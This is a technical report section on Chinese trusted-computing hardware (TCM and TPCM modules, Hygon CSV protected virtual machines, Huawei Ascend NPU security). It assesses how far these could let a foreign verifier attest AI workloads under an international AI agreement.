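The current TCM's programming interface is similar to that of TPM 2.0. The commands in GM/T 0012 fall into almost the same families, and many differ only in their prefix. For example, TPM2_Startup becomes TCM2_Startup. Both also distinguish between a full reset, a restart and waking from sleep.

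The TPM has also moved towards the Chinese standards. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) includes China's SM2, SM3 and SM4 algorithms. *Supported Hash Algorithms*, part of the documentation for the commonly used tpm2-tools programs, lists SM3 as an option, though a given chip may not support it.

| Point | TPM 2.0 | TCM |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Trusted Computing Group; also an ISO/IEC standard | State Cryptography Administration |
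| Algorithms | Mainly RSA, ECDSA, SHA-2 and AES; SM2, SM3 and SM4 optional | SM2, SM3 and SM4 |
| Chip identity | Endorsement key | Endorsement key |
| Signing reports | Separate attestation keys | Separate attestation keys |
| Registers | Each new measurement changes the running hash | Same rule |
| Assurance | The ISO/IEC standard sets no level | Chinese certification tests against GM/T 0028 |
| Power over the main processor | None | None |

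The row on assurance is based on a preview from BSI, the British standards body. According to the preview, ISO/IEC 11889, the ISO version of the TPM standard, does not define any level of assurance. Western buyers rely on separate certification schemes for assurance.

One difference, dating from the TCM's early design, is the "double-certificate structure" that Shen Changxiang and colleagues list among its innovations. In Chinese practice, this usually means one certificate for signing and another for encryption, with a central key-management system that generates the encryption keys and can recover them. A recovered encryption key could expose data but would not let anyone forge a report, which requires the signing key.

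The two modules do nearly the same job for a verifier, and software written for one should be fairly easy to adapt to the other. The difference is which companies and officials are behind the endorsement certificate.

### What the TPCM adds

The national standard for the TPCM is GB/T 40650, *Trusted platform control module* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2021), which has been in force since May 2022. Its drafters include Huada Semiconductor, Shen's university, Alibaba, the server maker Inspur and a research institute of the state shipbuilding group. The standard splits a machine into a computing component, which does the ordinary work, and a protection component, which runs in parallel. The TPCM is part of the protection component and has its own hardware, firmware and software. It must be the first part of the machine to run.

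Besides measuring and reporting, the TPCM performs "active control", enforcing a policy on the computing component. GB/T 40650 also provides for a disabled state, in which the module only answers queries and accepts the command to enable it. A verifier would need evidence that the TPCM had stayed enabled throughout the period in question.

The TPCM improves on a well-designed TPM system by less than Shen's account implies. Huawei's *Trusted Boot* describes a TPM-based start-up on Kunpeng servers in which a hardware-protected root in the processor already checks the BIOS's signature and measures the BIOS. The TPCM is more distinctive in that it keeps checking after start-up and can act on what it finds.

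### One start-up on a Kunpeng server

Huawei puts the TPCM inside the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on a server's main board through which administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. The BMC has its own processor and power supply, and it normally starts first. In the Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance's *Technical Specification for TPCM Based on BMC* (2025), which Huawei helped draft, the TPCM must run on an independent core of the BMC chip. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* and Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture* describe the company's version. Together with the alliance's specification, they give the following sequence:

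1. Power reaches the BMC chip. Its trusted core starts before the core that handles ordinary server management.
2. The trusted core measures the BMC's own bootloader and operating system, then the trusted software base, which is the program that applies the security policy. A separate TCM chip supplies the cryptography.
3. The TPCM measures the BIOS and compares the hash with a stored reference value. The main processor has not yet run anything. Huawei states that this closes a gap of hundreds of milliseconds in which an attacker could tamper with the system.
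4. The BIOS runs. An agent inside it helps the TPCM check shim, a small program that starts the bootloader. Shim does the same for the bootloader, GRUB, which then does so for the operating system's core and start-up files.
5. After submitting a hash, the software can ask the TPCM for the result. The reply is 0 for success and 1 for failure.
6. Once the operating system is running, another agent collects data about programs and the system's state. The trusted software base judges this against the policy.

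Steps 4 and 6 need support from the operating system. Huawei started the Linux distribution openEuler, whose documentation, *Trusted Platform Control Module*, describes how openEuler's versions of shim and GRUB2 can take these measurements. The agent for the running system comes from another company, HTTC.

From step 4 onwards, the TPCM often checks a hash that the main computer has sent it. In the alliance's suggested message format, the bootloader sends a file type, a hash and a version number, but not the file. This works during start-up as long as something trustworthy has checked each sender before it runs. After start-up, the hashes are harder to trust, because an attacker who takes over the operating system might also control the agent and make it send the hashes of clean files.

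The alliance's specification partly addresses this by requiring the trusted software base to measure the agent too. The protection component can also access all of the computing component's resources, including its memory, so in principle the TPCM could inspect the operating system without relying on it. How well this works against a capable attacker depends on the products and can't be determined from the specification.

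The published support is also narrow. openEuler lists one compatible server, the TaiShan 200 model 2280, with one type of BMC card. The boot files openEuler names all belong to the main processor. An AI accelerator's firmware would need separate evidence, which the security features of Huawei's Ascend chips may provide.

### Who decides what counts as approved

The TPCM is designed to help a company protect its servers from intruders. A central program, the trusted management centre, distributes the policy and the reference values to every server, and the TPCM then checks each server against them. According to openEuler's documentation, this program comes from a third-party vendor.

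Under an AI agreement, the prover would normally run that centre. It could add a forbidden training program to the approved list, and every TPCM would correctly return 0 when the program started. The verifier could therefore conclude from a pass only that the machine was running programs the prover had approved.

The verifier needs the measurements themselves, signed together with its nonce, to compare with its own list. The TCM's signed registers and event log suit this purpose. *基于TPCM可信根的可信网络连接设计与实现* describes a system in which computers exchange reports signed by their TPCMs before they connect. An agreement would have to specify a report format that includes the individual measurements.

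### Who issues the certificates

GM/T 0011 specifies only that "a trusted party" signs the endorsement certificate, which could be the manufacturer or a separate authority. For attestation keys, the standard refers to a third-party certificate authority, which can require proof that a key resides in a TCM before certifying it.

In KunpengSecL, Huawei's open-source attestation software, the attestation service certifies these keys through its own authority, the PrivacyCA. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* (2022), the software worked with TPMs at launch, and support for TCM and TPCM was planned for later. A company checking its own servers can sensibly run this authority itself, but under an agreement the same arrangement would mean the prover certifies its own keys.

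The verifier could run the authority instead. In TPM 2.0's procedure for this, the authority encrypts a random secret to the chip's endorsement key and names the attestation key it is about to certify. The chip releases the secret only if it holds both keys, and the authority issues the certificate once it gets the secret back. The TCM's commands are similar enough that the procedure should carry over with SM algorithms. The procedure shows that the attestation key belongs to a chip with a particular endorsement key, but the verifier still depends on whoever signed the endorsement certificate for proof that the chip is genuine.

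That signer may need a licence from the Chinese state. According to Digital Policy Alert, regulations in force since July 2023 require providers of electronic certification services to obtain a licence from the national cryptography authority. This rule would probably cover a commercial authority that certified endorsement keys, but it might not cover a manufacturer signing for its own chips.

### What Chinese certification tests

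The State Cryptography Administration both publishes the TCM standards and regulates the laboratories that test products against them. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the administration's rules for testing institutions took effect in November 2023. A US verifier would see little independence in this arrangement, though it makes testing consistent.

The official catalogue of products eligible for certification, *商用密码产品认证目录（第一批）* (2020), lists the TCM under its seventeenth entry. Laboratories test it against GM/T 0011, GM/T 0012, GM/T 0028, which sets general security requirements for cryptographic modules, and a separate standard for the supporting software. The module must use approved Chinese algorithms, and its random numbers must pass statistical tests.

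Such tests can catch a poor generator, but not one deliberately rigged in the way described earlier. The certification procedure, *商用密码产品认证规则* (2020), includes type testing, in which a laboratory examines samples of a product. A vendor working with the state could submit unrigged samples and ship different chips.

The catalogue has no entry for the TPCM itself. Huawei reports that its Kunpeng system has an "enhanced-level" certification under Trusted Computing 3.0 but does not name the certifier or describe the tests, so the report is weak evidence for trusting a component that has access to the whole machine.

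### What foreigners can obtain

The specifications are easy to get. ChineseStandard.net, a commercial seller, lists English translations of GM/T 0012 for $1,820, GM/T 0011 for $2,360 and GB/T 40650 for $249. The alliance's BMC specification is available for free in Chinese. A verifier could use these specifications to write its own software to request and check TCM reports.

The public overview pages for Kunpeng's trusted computing don't name an authority for its TCM's endorsement key or provide a root certificate. The parties would have to exchange both under the agreement, along with reference hashes for closed firmware, in a way that prevents the prover from secretly substituting another root later.

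Test reports are even harder to obtain. Steptoe notes that Chinese testing institutions must protect any state secrets or trade secrets they learn. A vendor could perhaps consent to release its own trade secrets, but releasing state secrets would need government approval. Without the report, the certificate shows that a product passed but omits most of what a verifier would want to know, such as which attacks the laboratory tried and whether it examined the circuit or only the module's responses.

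Independent analysis could fill some of this gap, but much of the published work comes from people close to the standards. *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a computer design built around GB/T 40650. Its co-authors include Shen Changxiang and Huang Jianhui. Huang helped draft that standard and lists a company affiliation alongside his university post. Feng, who wrote an English-language book on the TPM and TCM, is at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which helped draft the State Cryptography Administration's standard for testing TCMs. Two computer companies, Legend and Tongfang, also helped draft that testing standard.

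Outsiders usually discover how a system fails. In 2019, TPM-FAIL recovered ECDSA signing keys from a certified TPM by timing its operations. No comparable attack on the Kunpeng TPCM seems to be public, but that may only mean that few outsiders have tried, so a verifier should not treat the lack of known flaws as evidence of security. It would do better to buy TCMs and TPCM-equipped servers on the open market, where trade rules allow, and attack them itself.

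### Control over the machine

A TCM can refuse to sign but cannot stop a computer from running, whereas the Kunpeng TPCM can. Huawei says that when a check fails, the TPCM can stop a process, block a software module from loading, disable a processor core or force a reboot. The protection component can access the main computer, but the main computer cannot directly access the protection component.

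A TPCM could help enforce an agreement by blocking unapproved programs before they run, if both governments had to approve every change to its policy. A TCM would only leave a record for someone to find. However, the benefit depends on the TPCM's firmware working as claimed, and Huawei supplies the chip and the main integration.

Besides producing a false report, malicious firmware could read the verifier's secret test questions from ordinary memory or, if it also has write access, change a program after measuring it. Memory encryption in the main processor might prevent some of this if the TPCM cannot access the processor's keys. Either way, the verifier would have to examine the BMC chip and its firmware as carefully as the TCM.

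The same power makes a TPCM hard to exchange across borders. Operators in China and the United States would object to a controller from the other country that could read their model weights and shut down their servers. A passive module such as a TPM or TCM would be easier to accept, because it can store and sign measurements without being able to read the computer's memory or turn the computer off.

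## Hygon's CSV protected virtual machines

A TCM or TPCM can help show which software a server is running, but neither stops the operator from reading that software's data. A verifier that wants to run secret test questions on a prover's machine needs a TEE as well. China Secure Virtualization (CSV) provides one on Hygon's server processors, the first of which used AMD designs under licence. Hygon has published Linux patches for CSV and a library for requesting and checking its attestation reports, so outsiders can read the code for most of the process.

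### Three generations

A Hygon processor with CSV contains a secure processor, a small separate computer inside the chip that runs Hygon's own firmware and manages the encryption keys. The first generation, CSV1, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with SM4 to hide it from the host (the hypervisor and the operating system it works with). But whenever a virtual machine pauses, the processor stores its registers, which hold the values it is working on, and under CSV1 the host can read them. CSV2 also encrypts the registers. Hygon engineer wojiaohanliyang writes in *2nd patchset for CSV3* (2024) that the interfaces of CSV1 and CSV2 are compatible with those of AMD's SEV and SEV-ES (Encrypted State).

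Encryption alone doesn't stop the host from writing to a virtual machine's memory. For instance, the host could replace a page with an old encrypted copy, and the virtual machine would carry on with outdated data. CSV3 therefore blocks the host from reading or writing the virtual machine's private memory. This protection matters to an AI verifier because a host that can alter a test program's memory may be able to alter the test result.

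AMD dealt with the same problem in SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging). SEV-SNP adds a reverse map table, which tracks who owns each page of memory (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026, *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*). The hypervisor still arranges the memory, and the hardware checks its arrangements against the table.

CSV3 differs from AMD's design here. Jiang's *Documentation/arch/x86*, Hygon's documentation of CSV for the Linux kernel, describes dedicated isolation hardware that only the secure processor can configure. The secure processor also maintains the tables that map the virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. The host hands over blocks of memory and no longer controls how the virtual machine uses them. This leaves a hostile host less to manipulate, but Hygon's firmware handles more tasks, and a mistake or backdoor in it would do more damage.

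| Generation | First Hygon chip | Protection added | Nearest AMD technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV1 | Hygon 2 | Encrypted memory | SEV |
| CSV2 | Hygon 3 | Encrypted registers | SEV-ES |
| CSV3 | Hygon 5 | Host cannot read or write private memory | SEV-SNP in purpose, with a different mechanism |

An agreement that relied on CSV should require CSV3, which rules out the older chips. It should also specify the software. yangge's *支持Hygon CSV 3 feature* had described CSV3 by April 2022, but wojiaohanliyang's *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest* noted in December 2024 that version 6.6 of the OpenAnolis project's Linux kernel could not yet request CSV3 reports.

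### An attestation step by step

Suppose that a US verifier has sent encrypted test questions to a Chinese data centre. It wants proof that the approved test program is running in a CSV guest (a virtual machine, as seen from the host) before it releases the key. Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0*, the open-source library, implements the following exchange:

1. The verifier sends a fresh challenge. The guest puts it into a 64-byte data field, adds a separate 16-byte nonce, and computes an SM3 hash of the two.
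2. The guest passes this request to the secure processor. According to wojiaohanliyang's *Support request attestation report from CSV guest*, only the guest itself can obtain its report. A CSV3 guest uses a special "secure call" for this.
3. The secure processor writes the report, including a hash of the guest's contents at launch, and signs it with SM2.
4. The guest returns the report to the verifier, together with the certificate for the signing key and the chip's serial number.
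5. The verifier uses the serial number to find the chip's other certificates. It checks each signature from Hygon's root key down to the report.
6. The verifier compares the challenge, launch measurement and policy with the values it expects. Hygon's code supplies the signature checks, but the verifier has to supply the reference measurement.

The verifier also needs to know that it is sending the key for the test questions to this guest and not to someone relaying the guest's messages. The guest can generate a key pair and fill half of the 64-byte field with the challenge and the other half with a hash of its public key. The verifier then encrypts the key for the test questions with the guest's public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

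### What the report contains

The report comes in two versions, and the newer one has more fields:

| Field | Size | Use to a verifier | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session key digest | 32 bytes | Identifies the public key used to communicate securely with the secure processor | Both |
| Guest identifier and guest version | 16 bytes each | Labels chosen by the guest's owner | Both |
| Challenge data | 64 bytes | Shows that the report is fresh | Both |
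| Nonce | 16 bytes | Ties the accompanying certificate to the request | Both |
| Launch measurement | 32 bytes | Identifies the software the guest started with | Both |
| Policy | 4 bytes | Shows what the host may do with the guest | Both |
| Firmware build | 4 bytes | Identifies the secure processor's firmware | 2 only |
| Run-time registers | Five of 32 bytes | Record events after launch | 2 only |

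The guest's owner sets the policy at launch and cannot change it later. Bits 0 to 6 each add a restriction when set, but bit 7 lets guests with the same owner share an address space identifier, the label the processor uses to tell guests apart. Bit 0 forbids debugging, and a verifier must require it, because a guest that allows debugging can expose its memory and still produce a validly signed report. Bit 1 forbids sharing keys with other guests, bit 2 requires CSV2, bit 3 forbids moving the guest to another machine, and bit 6 forbids moving it to a machine without CSV3. A verifier requiring only these five restrictions, with bit 7 off, would expect the lowest eight bits to equal 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 64 = 79.

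Bit 6 restricts where the guest can be moved, but neither it nor any other field shows whether the guest is currently running under CSV3. The verifier would have to establish this another way, for example by approving only start-up code that halts without CSV3.

In version 1, the secure processor also scrambles the fields by XORing them with a random 32-bit number, which it includes in the report without signing. Anyone can undo the scrambling, so it hides nothing. An attacker who changed the number would alter the measurement the verifier reads, but would also alter the challenge, so a verifier that checks the challenge would notice. Version 2 drops the scrambling, and its signature covers every field.

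### Which key signs which

Hygon's *csv_rs/certs/mod.rs*, a file in the library, names six kinds of key. All of them use SM2 with SM3. The signatures that connect them form a chain:

HRK → HSK → CEK → PEK → attestation report

The Hygon Root Key (HRK) signs its own certificate and that of the Hygon Signing Key (HSK). The HSK signs the certificate of each chip's Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), as Hygon's *csv_rs/certs/chain.rs* shows. Hygon's *csv_rs/certs/csv/chain.rs* shows that the CEK and the machine owner's key both sign the certificate of the Platform Endorsement Key (PEK). The PEK signs the reports, as well as the certificate of a Platform Diffie-Hellman key (PDH), which sets up encrypted sessions with the secure processor.

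| Key | Who holds it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| HRK | Hygon | Certify a false HSK, and through it any number of imaginary chips |
| HSK | Hygon | Certify imaginary chips |
| CEK | One chip | Certify a false PEK and forge that chip's reports |
| PEK | One chip | Forge that chip's reports |
| Owner's key (OCA) | The machine's owner | Mark other machines as belonging to the owner |

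Replacing a stolen PEK would not be enough to stop forgeries, because the CEK's signature on the old certificate remains valid. The library's chain check verifies only signatures and does not check for revoked keys. A verifier should therefore keep its own record of each chip's current PEK.

To count machines, a verifier should count CEKs. The attestation report's signature does not cover the chip's serial number, which is sent alongside the report with the PEK certificate. A keyed hash protects the serial number and the certificate, but its key is the nonce, which anyone who has the report can read. A false serial number should still fail at the next step, because it would lead the verifier to another chip's CEK, which never signed this PEK.

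### Where a foreign verifier gets the certificates

The library includes a copy of the root certificate and lists Hygon's certificate server as its source. It downloads the HSK and CEK certificates from the same server using the chip's serial number, with no account or password. It can also read copies saved on the verifier's computer.

Saved copies of Hygon's certificates would suit an agreement better than live downloads. Hygon's server could stop responding during a dispute, and Hygon could see from its records which chips the verifier was checking and when. More seriously, Hygon could add a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist at any time. To avoid this, the parties could exchange the root certificate and a complete list of CEK certificates at the start. Each later addition would then need an explanation, such as a delivery of new servers that inspectors could examine.

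Besides these certificates, a laboratory outside China would need a set of "Hygon General Security Certificates" to test a chip. *Add HGSC_CERT_IMPORT ioctl interface for Hygon CPUs* (Han, 2024) explains that CSV does not work until someone loads this set into the processor. In Han's test, a CSV guest failed to start without them and started normally once they were loaded. An agreement should oblige the prover to supply them for any chips the verifier buys for testing.

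### What the owner's certificate changes

A PEK certificate can carry two signatures. One is from the CEK and shows that the PEK belongs to a Hygon chip. The other is from the Owner Certificate Authority (OCA), a key that the machine's owner can supply. A cloud company could use the OCA signature to show customers that a server belongs to its fleet.

Hygon's library requires both signatures, so an owner cannot use the OCA to bypass Hygon. But the OCA certificate is self-signed, and the library accepts any valid one. The OCA signature therefore proves ownership only if the verifier already knows which OCA key to expect.

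The verifier could take over this role. Its inspectors would examine each server in person and sign its PEK with an OCA key that the verifier keeps at home. The verifier would then accept only reports from PEKs that carried its signature. Hygon could still certify a chip that doesn't exist, but that chip would lack the verifier's signature. Installing a new PEK would also remove the old approval, so the operator would have to ask the inspectors back.

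This arrangement would work only if the inspectors were sure that the PEK they signed came from the chip in front of them. The verifier would also still depend on Hygon to supply trustworthy keys and firmware.

### Run-time measurement registers

The launch measurement does not change if the guest later loads a test program or a new model. In July 2025, wojiaohanliyang proposed in *Hygon* that the OpenAnolis kernel support run-time measurement registers (RTMRs) in CSV3 and that the attestation report include them.

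Version 2 of the report has five of these registers. Register 0 always holds the launch measurement, which leaves four for later events. An approved guest could, for example, hash the test program into register 1 and the model's weights into register 2 before loading either. The verifier would then see in one signed report which test had run on which model.

The guest's own software does the measuring, so the registers are only as trustworthy as the software covered by the launch measurement. That software would have to measure every file before using it and have no bugs that let an intruder in. If the registers follow the usual hashing rule, an intruder could not erase earlier entries but could stop the guest from adding new ones.

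The verifier also has to require the newer report format, because a version 1 report can be valid without containing any run-time registers. Even when a program uses the newer request, Hygon's library asks for a version 1 report unless the program sets a flag.

### Hygon's accelerators

Hygon also makes AI accelerators, which it calls DCUs, and the same library handles their attestation. The chain is shorter because the accelerator's CEK signs the report directly. Each report contains the chip's identifier, 64 bytes of challenge data and one 32-byte measurement. Unlike in a CSV report, the signature covers the chip's identifier.

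These reports leave the verifier with two gaps. The library gathers reports from all the accelerators it finds, but it signals a failure for missing reports only if it gets none. If seven of eight accelerators answered, the result would still be a valid set of seven, so the verifier has to know how many to expect. The reports also don't show which virtual machine is using an accelerator, so an operator could run the model on unmonitored chips and forward the challenge to idle ones elsewhere. Placing a hash of the accelerator reports in the guest's challenge field would link them to the guest's evidence, but it would not prove that the guest's work was running on those accelerators.

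### How much of CSV comes from AMD

OpenAnolis, the Chinese Linux community behind the kernel discussed above, says in its white book on confidential computing that Hygon developed CSV independently. That may be fair for CSV3's memory isolation, but the rest of the design stays close to AMD's. Hygon's Linux driver uses AMD's existing code to handle any command that CSV shares with SEV. In the file that checks Hygon's certificate chain, the variable for Hygon's signing key is still called "ask", AMD's abbreviation for its own signing key.

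Hygon's hardware also descends from AMD's. Wen (2018), in *x86/kvm*, added Linux support for Hygon's Dhyana processor and explained that the chip had the same virtualization feature as AMD's family 17h, which includes the Zen 1 design. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64172* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database, states that Hygon's family 18h derives from Zen 1 silicon and shares its hardware bug in delivering interrupts to virtual machines.

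Newer Hygon chips may differ more from Zen 1. Fu (2026) submitted a set of Linux patches, *Add support for Hygon Family 18h model 4h~8h processors*, for several more models with the same family number. The family number doesn't show how much of the processor Hygon has redesigned, so a flaw in Zen 1 is a reason to test a current Hygon chip but doesn't prove that the chip is vulnerable.

### Earlier attacks on SEV

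Researchers found weaknesses in SEV before AMD sold any SEV processors. In *Secure Encrypted Virtualization is Unsecure!*, Du, Ying and colleagues (2017) simulated SEV on a Ryzen machine with related memory encryption. Because SEV did not protect the integrity of memory, they could gain full administrative control of a protected guest in tens of seconds. The paper lists their employer as Tangram Technologies in Shanghai, so it should not count as Hygon's own security research. CSV1 and CSV2 follow the same generations of AMD's design, and CSV3's isolation is meant to prevent this kind of attack.

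The study also found that AMD's encryption always produced the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, a weakness that TEE.fail later exploited. CSV3's isolation hardware stops the host's software from reading a guest's memory, but it can't stop someone from attaching a device to the memory modules. A laboratory with a Hygon server could test whether the server's SM4 encryption repeats in the same way.

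*Ditto* (2024), a paper on protected virtual machines, groups the many published attacks on them by type. CSV2 addresses attacks that read unencrypted registers, and CSV3 addresses those that manipulate the mapping of memory. Other attacks exploit faults in the processor's internal design or use side channels, such as timing and memory-access patterns. *Ditto* notes that AMD, Intel and Arm commonly leave side channels out of their threat models. According to OpenAnolis, CSV gives each virtual machine separate cache resources, which might reduce some side-channel leakage.

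For a verifier, attacks on attestation are more serious. In 2019 Robert Buhren and colleagues showed that flaws in the secure processor's firmware exposed the CEKs of AMD's first EPYC server chips. New firmware did not fully solve the problem, because attackers could reinstall the old version. Hygon's policy format lets a guest's owner set minimum versions for the HSK and CEK, which suggests that Hygon can retire old keys. How well this works depends on whether an attacker with old firmware could still obtain the new keys.

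### Recent flaws in AMD processors

Researchers disclosed three flaws in 2025 and 2026 that affected SEV-SNP, the most advanced generation of AMD's SEV. In February 2025 Google researchers reported a flaw in how AMD processors check the signature on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found in the part of the processor that tracks a program's stack. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) describes a flaw that researchers at ETH Zurich found in how AMD chips route memory traffic.

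| Flaw | AMD designs affected | Guarantee lost | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode signature | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Secrecy and integrity of the guest | Microcode and firmware updates |
| StackWarp | Zen 1 to Zen 5, with hyperthreading on | Integrity of the guest, up to complete takeover | Microcode updates |
| Fabricked | Confirmed on Zen 5; updates also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Secrecy and integrity of the guest, and the truth of attestation reports | Firmware updates |

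The researchers demonstrated all three flaws on AMD processors, and none of these accounts reports a test on Hygon chips. Some of the flaws are more likely than others to affect Hygon chips, because Hygon's and AMD's designs share a common origin.

The microcode flaw affects Zen 1, so Hygon's processors may have inherited it unless Hygon replaced AMD's method of checking signatures. An operator who installed altered microcode could change how the processor executed the approved program without changing the program's measurement.

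StackWarp also affects AMD processors as far back as Zen 1. CSV3's memory isolation might not prevent it, because the error occurs inside the processor core running the guest. Turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core, prevents the attack on AMD chips. An agreement could require hyperthreading to be off on Hygon servers too, but CSV's attestation report has no field showing whether it is.

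Fabricked is the least likely of the three to carry over directly, because it depends on SEV-SNP's reverse map table, which Zen 1 did not have, and CSV3 isolates memory differently. CSV3 could still have a related flaw. Fabricked works because AMD chips relied on the server's start-up firmware to lock certain settings, even though the machine's operator controls that firmware. CSV3's isolation hardware also has to be set up during start-up, so a tester should check whether the operator's firmware can interfere.

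Hygon's customers would need fixes from Hygon, because AMD makes its updates for its own chips. For each flaw, a verifier should ask Hygon to state in writing which models are affected and which update fixes them. It would then want proof that the prover had installed the update. Version 2 of the attestation report identifies the secure processor's firmware build but has no separate field for microcode, so fixes for the microcode flaw or StackWarp might not show up in it.

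AMD also issued no patch for its first two generations of EPYC processors when CISPA researchers disclosed an earlier flaw called CacheWarp, explaining that SEV and SEV-ES were not designed to protect memory integrity. Hygon could reasonably take the same position on CSV1 and CSV2.

### Why few attacks on CSV are public

Published attacks on Hygon's chips seem to be scarce, but this is weak evidence that the chips are secure, because they have not been tested as heavily as AMD's. AMD and Intel sell their server chips worldwide, and outside researchers examine them constantly. Weerasena and colleagues (one of the three works for AMD) report that Google's security review of Intel TDX, another technology for protecting virtual machines, considered 81 possible routes of attack and confirmed ten flaws. Hygon, which is on the US Entity List, sells mainly in China and attracts far less attention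 from Western laboratories.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a verifier initially sees an 80% chance that CSV3 has a serious flaw. If outside testing were thorough enough to reveal such a flaw nine times in ten, the lack of any report would reduce the chance to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 29%.

If testing would reveal the flaw only one time in twenty, the chance would barely move:

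(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2) ≈ 79%.

These probabilities are invented, but Hygon's situation is probably closer to the second case.

Flaws discovered inside China may also remain unpublished for some time. Since September 2021, companies have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The Chinese government could therefore know about a weakness in Hygon's chips well before a US verifier did, and under an AI agreement it would have a reason to exploit it.

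A verifier could buy Hygon servers and attack them as a test, as it could with TPCM-equipped servers. Its testers could start by trying the attacks already published against AMD chips.

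## Security features of Huawei's Ascend accelerators

A verifier cannot be sure from Hygon's accelerator reports which virtual machine is using the chip. Huawei describes a more ambitious design for its Ascend accelerators, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs). In this design, the NPU is itself a TEE and shuts out the host (the server's main processor and all the software on it). According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 is the flagship AI chip that Huawei will produce in 2026.

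Huawei (2025) lists what these features do in a September white paper on the security of its computing infrastructure, but gives few details of how they work. Researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich have described a similar design in much more detail, first in *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) and then in *GUARDAIN*, which the same group presented at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Huawei does not say whether its product follows this design, so a verifier should not assume that results for the researchers' prototype apply to the product.

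### The root of trust and layered identity

According to the white paper, Ascend NPUs and Huawei's BMC chips each have a built-in hardware root of trust that supports secure boot. The BMC chips also house the Kunpeng TPCM. The white paper names two pieces of boot code for Ascend, BSBC and BaseBIOS, which also appear in Huawei's documentation for Kunpeng processors. On Kunpeng, BSBC sits in read-only memory. It reads a public key from the header of BaseBIOS, hashes the key, and compares the result with a hash burned into the chip's fuses. If the two match, BSBC verifies a further certificate, which BaseBIOS then uses to check the later firmware.

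The root of trust also supports DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a public standard for deriving a chip's identity in layers. The chip starts with a unique secret, s₀. Before each layer of firmware runs, the layer below combines its own secret with a hash of the new code:

s₁ = F(s₀, m₁), s₂ = F(s₁, m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the measurements of the first and second layers, and F is a one-way function. Each layer passes on the new secret and blocks access to its own. If someone alters the second layer, m₂ changes, and so do s₂ and every key derived from it, so the altered firmware cannot sign with the old key. A legitimate update also changes the key, and the layer below has to certify the new one.

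DICE does not protect against a vendor that kept a copy of s₀. The function F is public and the vendor knows the firmware hashes, so the vendor could compute every later secret without the chip. Dhar and colleagues state that the vendor programs the NPU's root key into fuses during manufacture, and Huawei's *Hardware RoT* describes the same practice for Kunpeng and BMC chips.

After start-up, Ascend continues to measure important files, access-control policies and the NPU's running state. The chip can then produce a report containing its identity and security status. Ascend servers also accept a standard TPM, which outsiders can check with ordinary tools, but it would mainly provide evidence about the host.

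### What the NPU TEE is meant to protect

The NPU TEE treats the host's operating system, drivers and AI software as untrusted. A "TEE extension component" connects the NPU to a protected bus and stops the host from reading the NPU's private memory. That memory holds the model's weights, the user's input, and the intermediate results a language model stores while it writes an answer. The NPU clears this memory before another user's task begins. Huawei says developers can keep using common tools such as PyTorch without changing their models.

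In a safety test, the verifier could send encrypted questions directly to the NPU. Both sides would rely on Huawei's component to block the host, but Huawei does not explain how the component works or how to confirm that it is active.

### Obfuscated weights

Huawei offers a separate feature called Privacy and Model Confidential Computing (PMCC), which disguises weights, inputs and outputs while the model runs. It inserts small operations into the model that run inside the NPU's protected environment and use secret "obfuscation factors" tied to that NPU. A thief who copied the disguised weights to another machine could not use them without those factors.

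Huawei has not published the transformation, but a small example shows how a computer can calculate with disguised numbers. Suppose part of a model multiplies the input (4, 5) by the weights (2, 3), giving 4·2 + 5·3 = 23. A secret rule swaps the two inputs, then multiplies the first by 10 and halves the second, giving (50, 2). The matching rule for the weights swaps them, then divides the first by 10 and doubles the second, giving (0.3, 4). The answer is still 50·0.3 + 2·4 = 23, although neither original list appears in the calculation.

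PMCC has two modes. In one, the user's computer disguises the request and restores the answer, so the server never has either in plain form. In the other, the server does both steps, which requires fewer changes to the user's software but lets the server see the plain request and answer. Huawei reports a performance loss below 1% when PMCC protects only the data, and around 5% when it protects the weights, with or without the data. The white paper does not say which models or chips produced these figures.

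Obfuscation usually gives weaker assurance than encryption, because the disguised numbers must keep enough structure for the calculation to work. Someone who has the public model that a secret one was adapted from might be able to exploit that structure. PMCC could also complicate attestation, because the same weights could look different on each NPU and so produce different hashes. To confirm that two chips were running the same model, a verifier would need each NPU to hash the original weights before disguising them.

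### GuardAIn from encrypted model to encrypted answer

GuardAIn, the research design, involves a company that owns a model, a user who owns the data, and a cloud provider that owns the machine, none of whom trust each other. In a safety test under an AI agreement, the prover would be both the model owner and the cloud provider, and the verifier would own the data, namely its secret test questions. The process works as follows:

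1. The NPU agrees on one secret key with the model owner, K_M, and another with the data owner, K_D. During this exchange it sends them a signed measurement of its firmware.
2. The model owner encrypts the weights and the operators, the small compiled programs that carry out steps such as multiplying matrices. The data owner encrypts the input. The host copies everything to the NPU without being able to read it.
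3. The host orders the NPU to run the model. Before decrypting anything, the NPU deletes the memory-map entries that let the host reach the model, the data and the working space. If this fails, the NPU stops.
4. The NPU checks that the host has submitted the right operators in the right order.
5. The NPU decrypts the model and the data in its own memory and runs the model.
6. The NPU encrypts the answer with K_D, wipes the input, and only then lets the host collect the encrypted answer.

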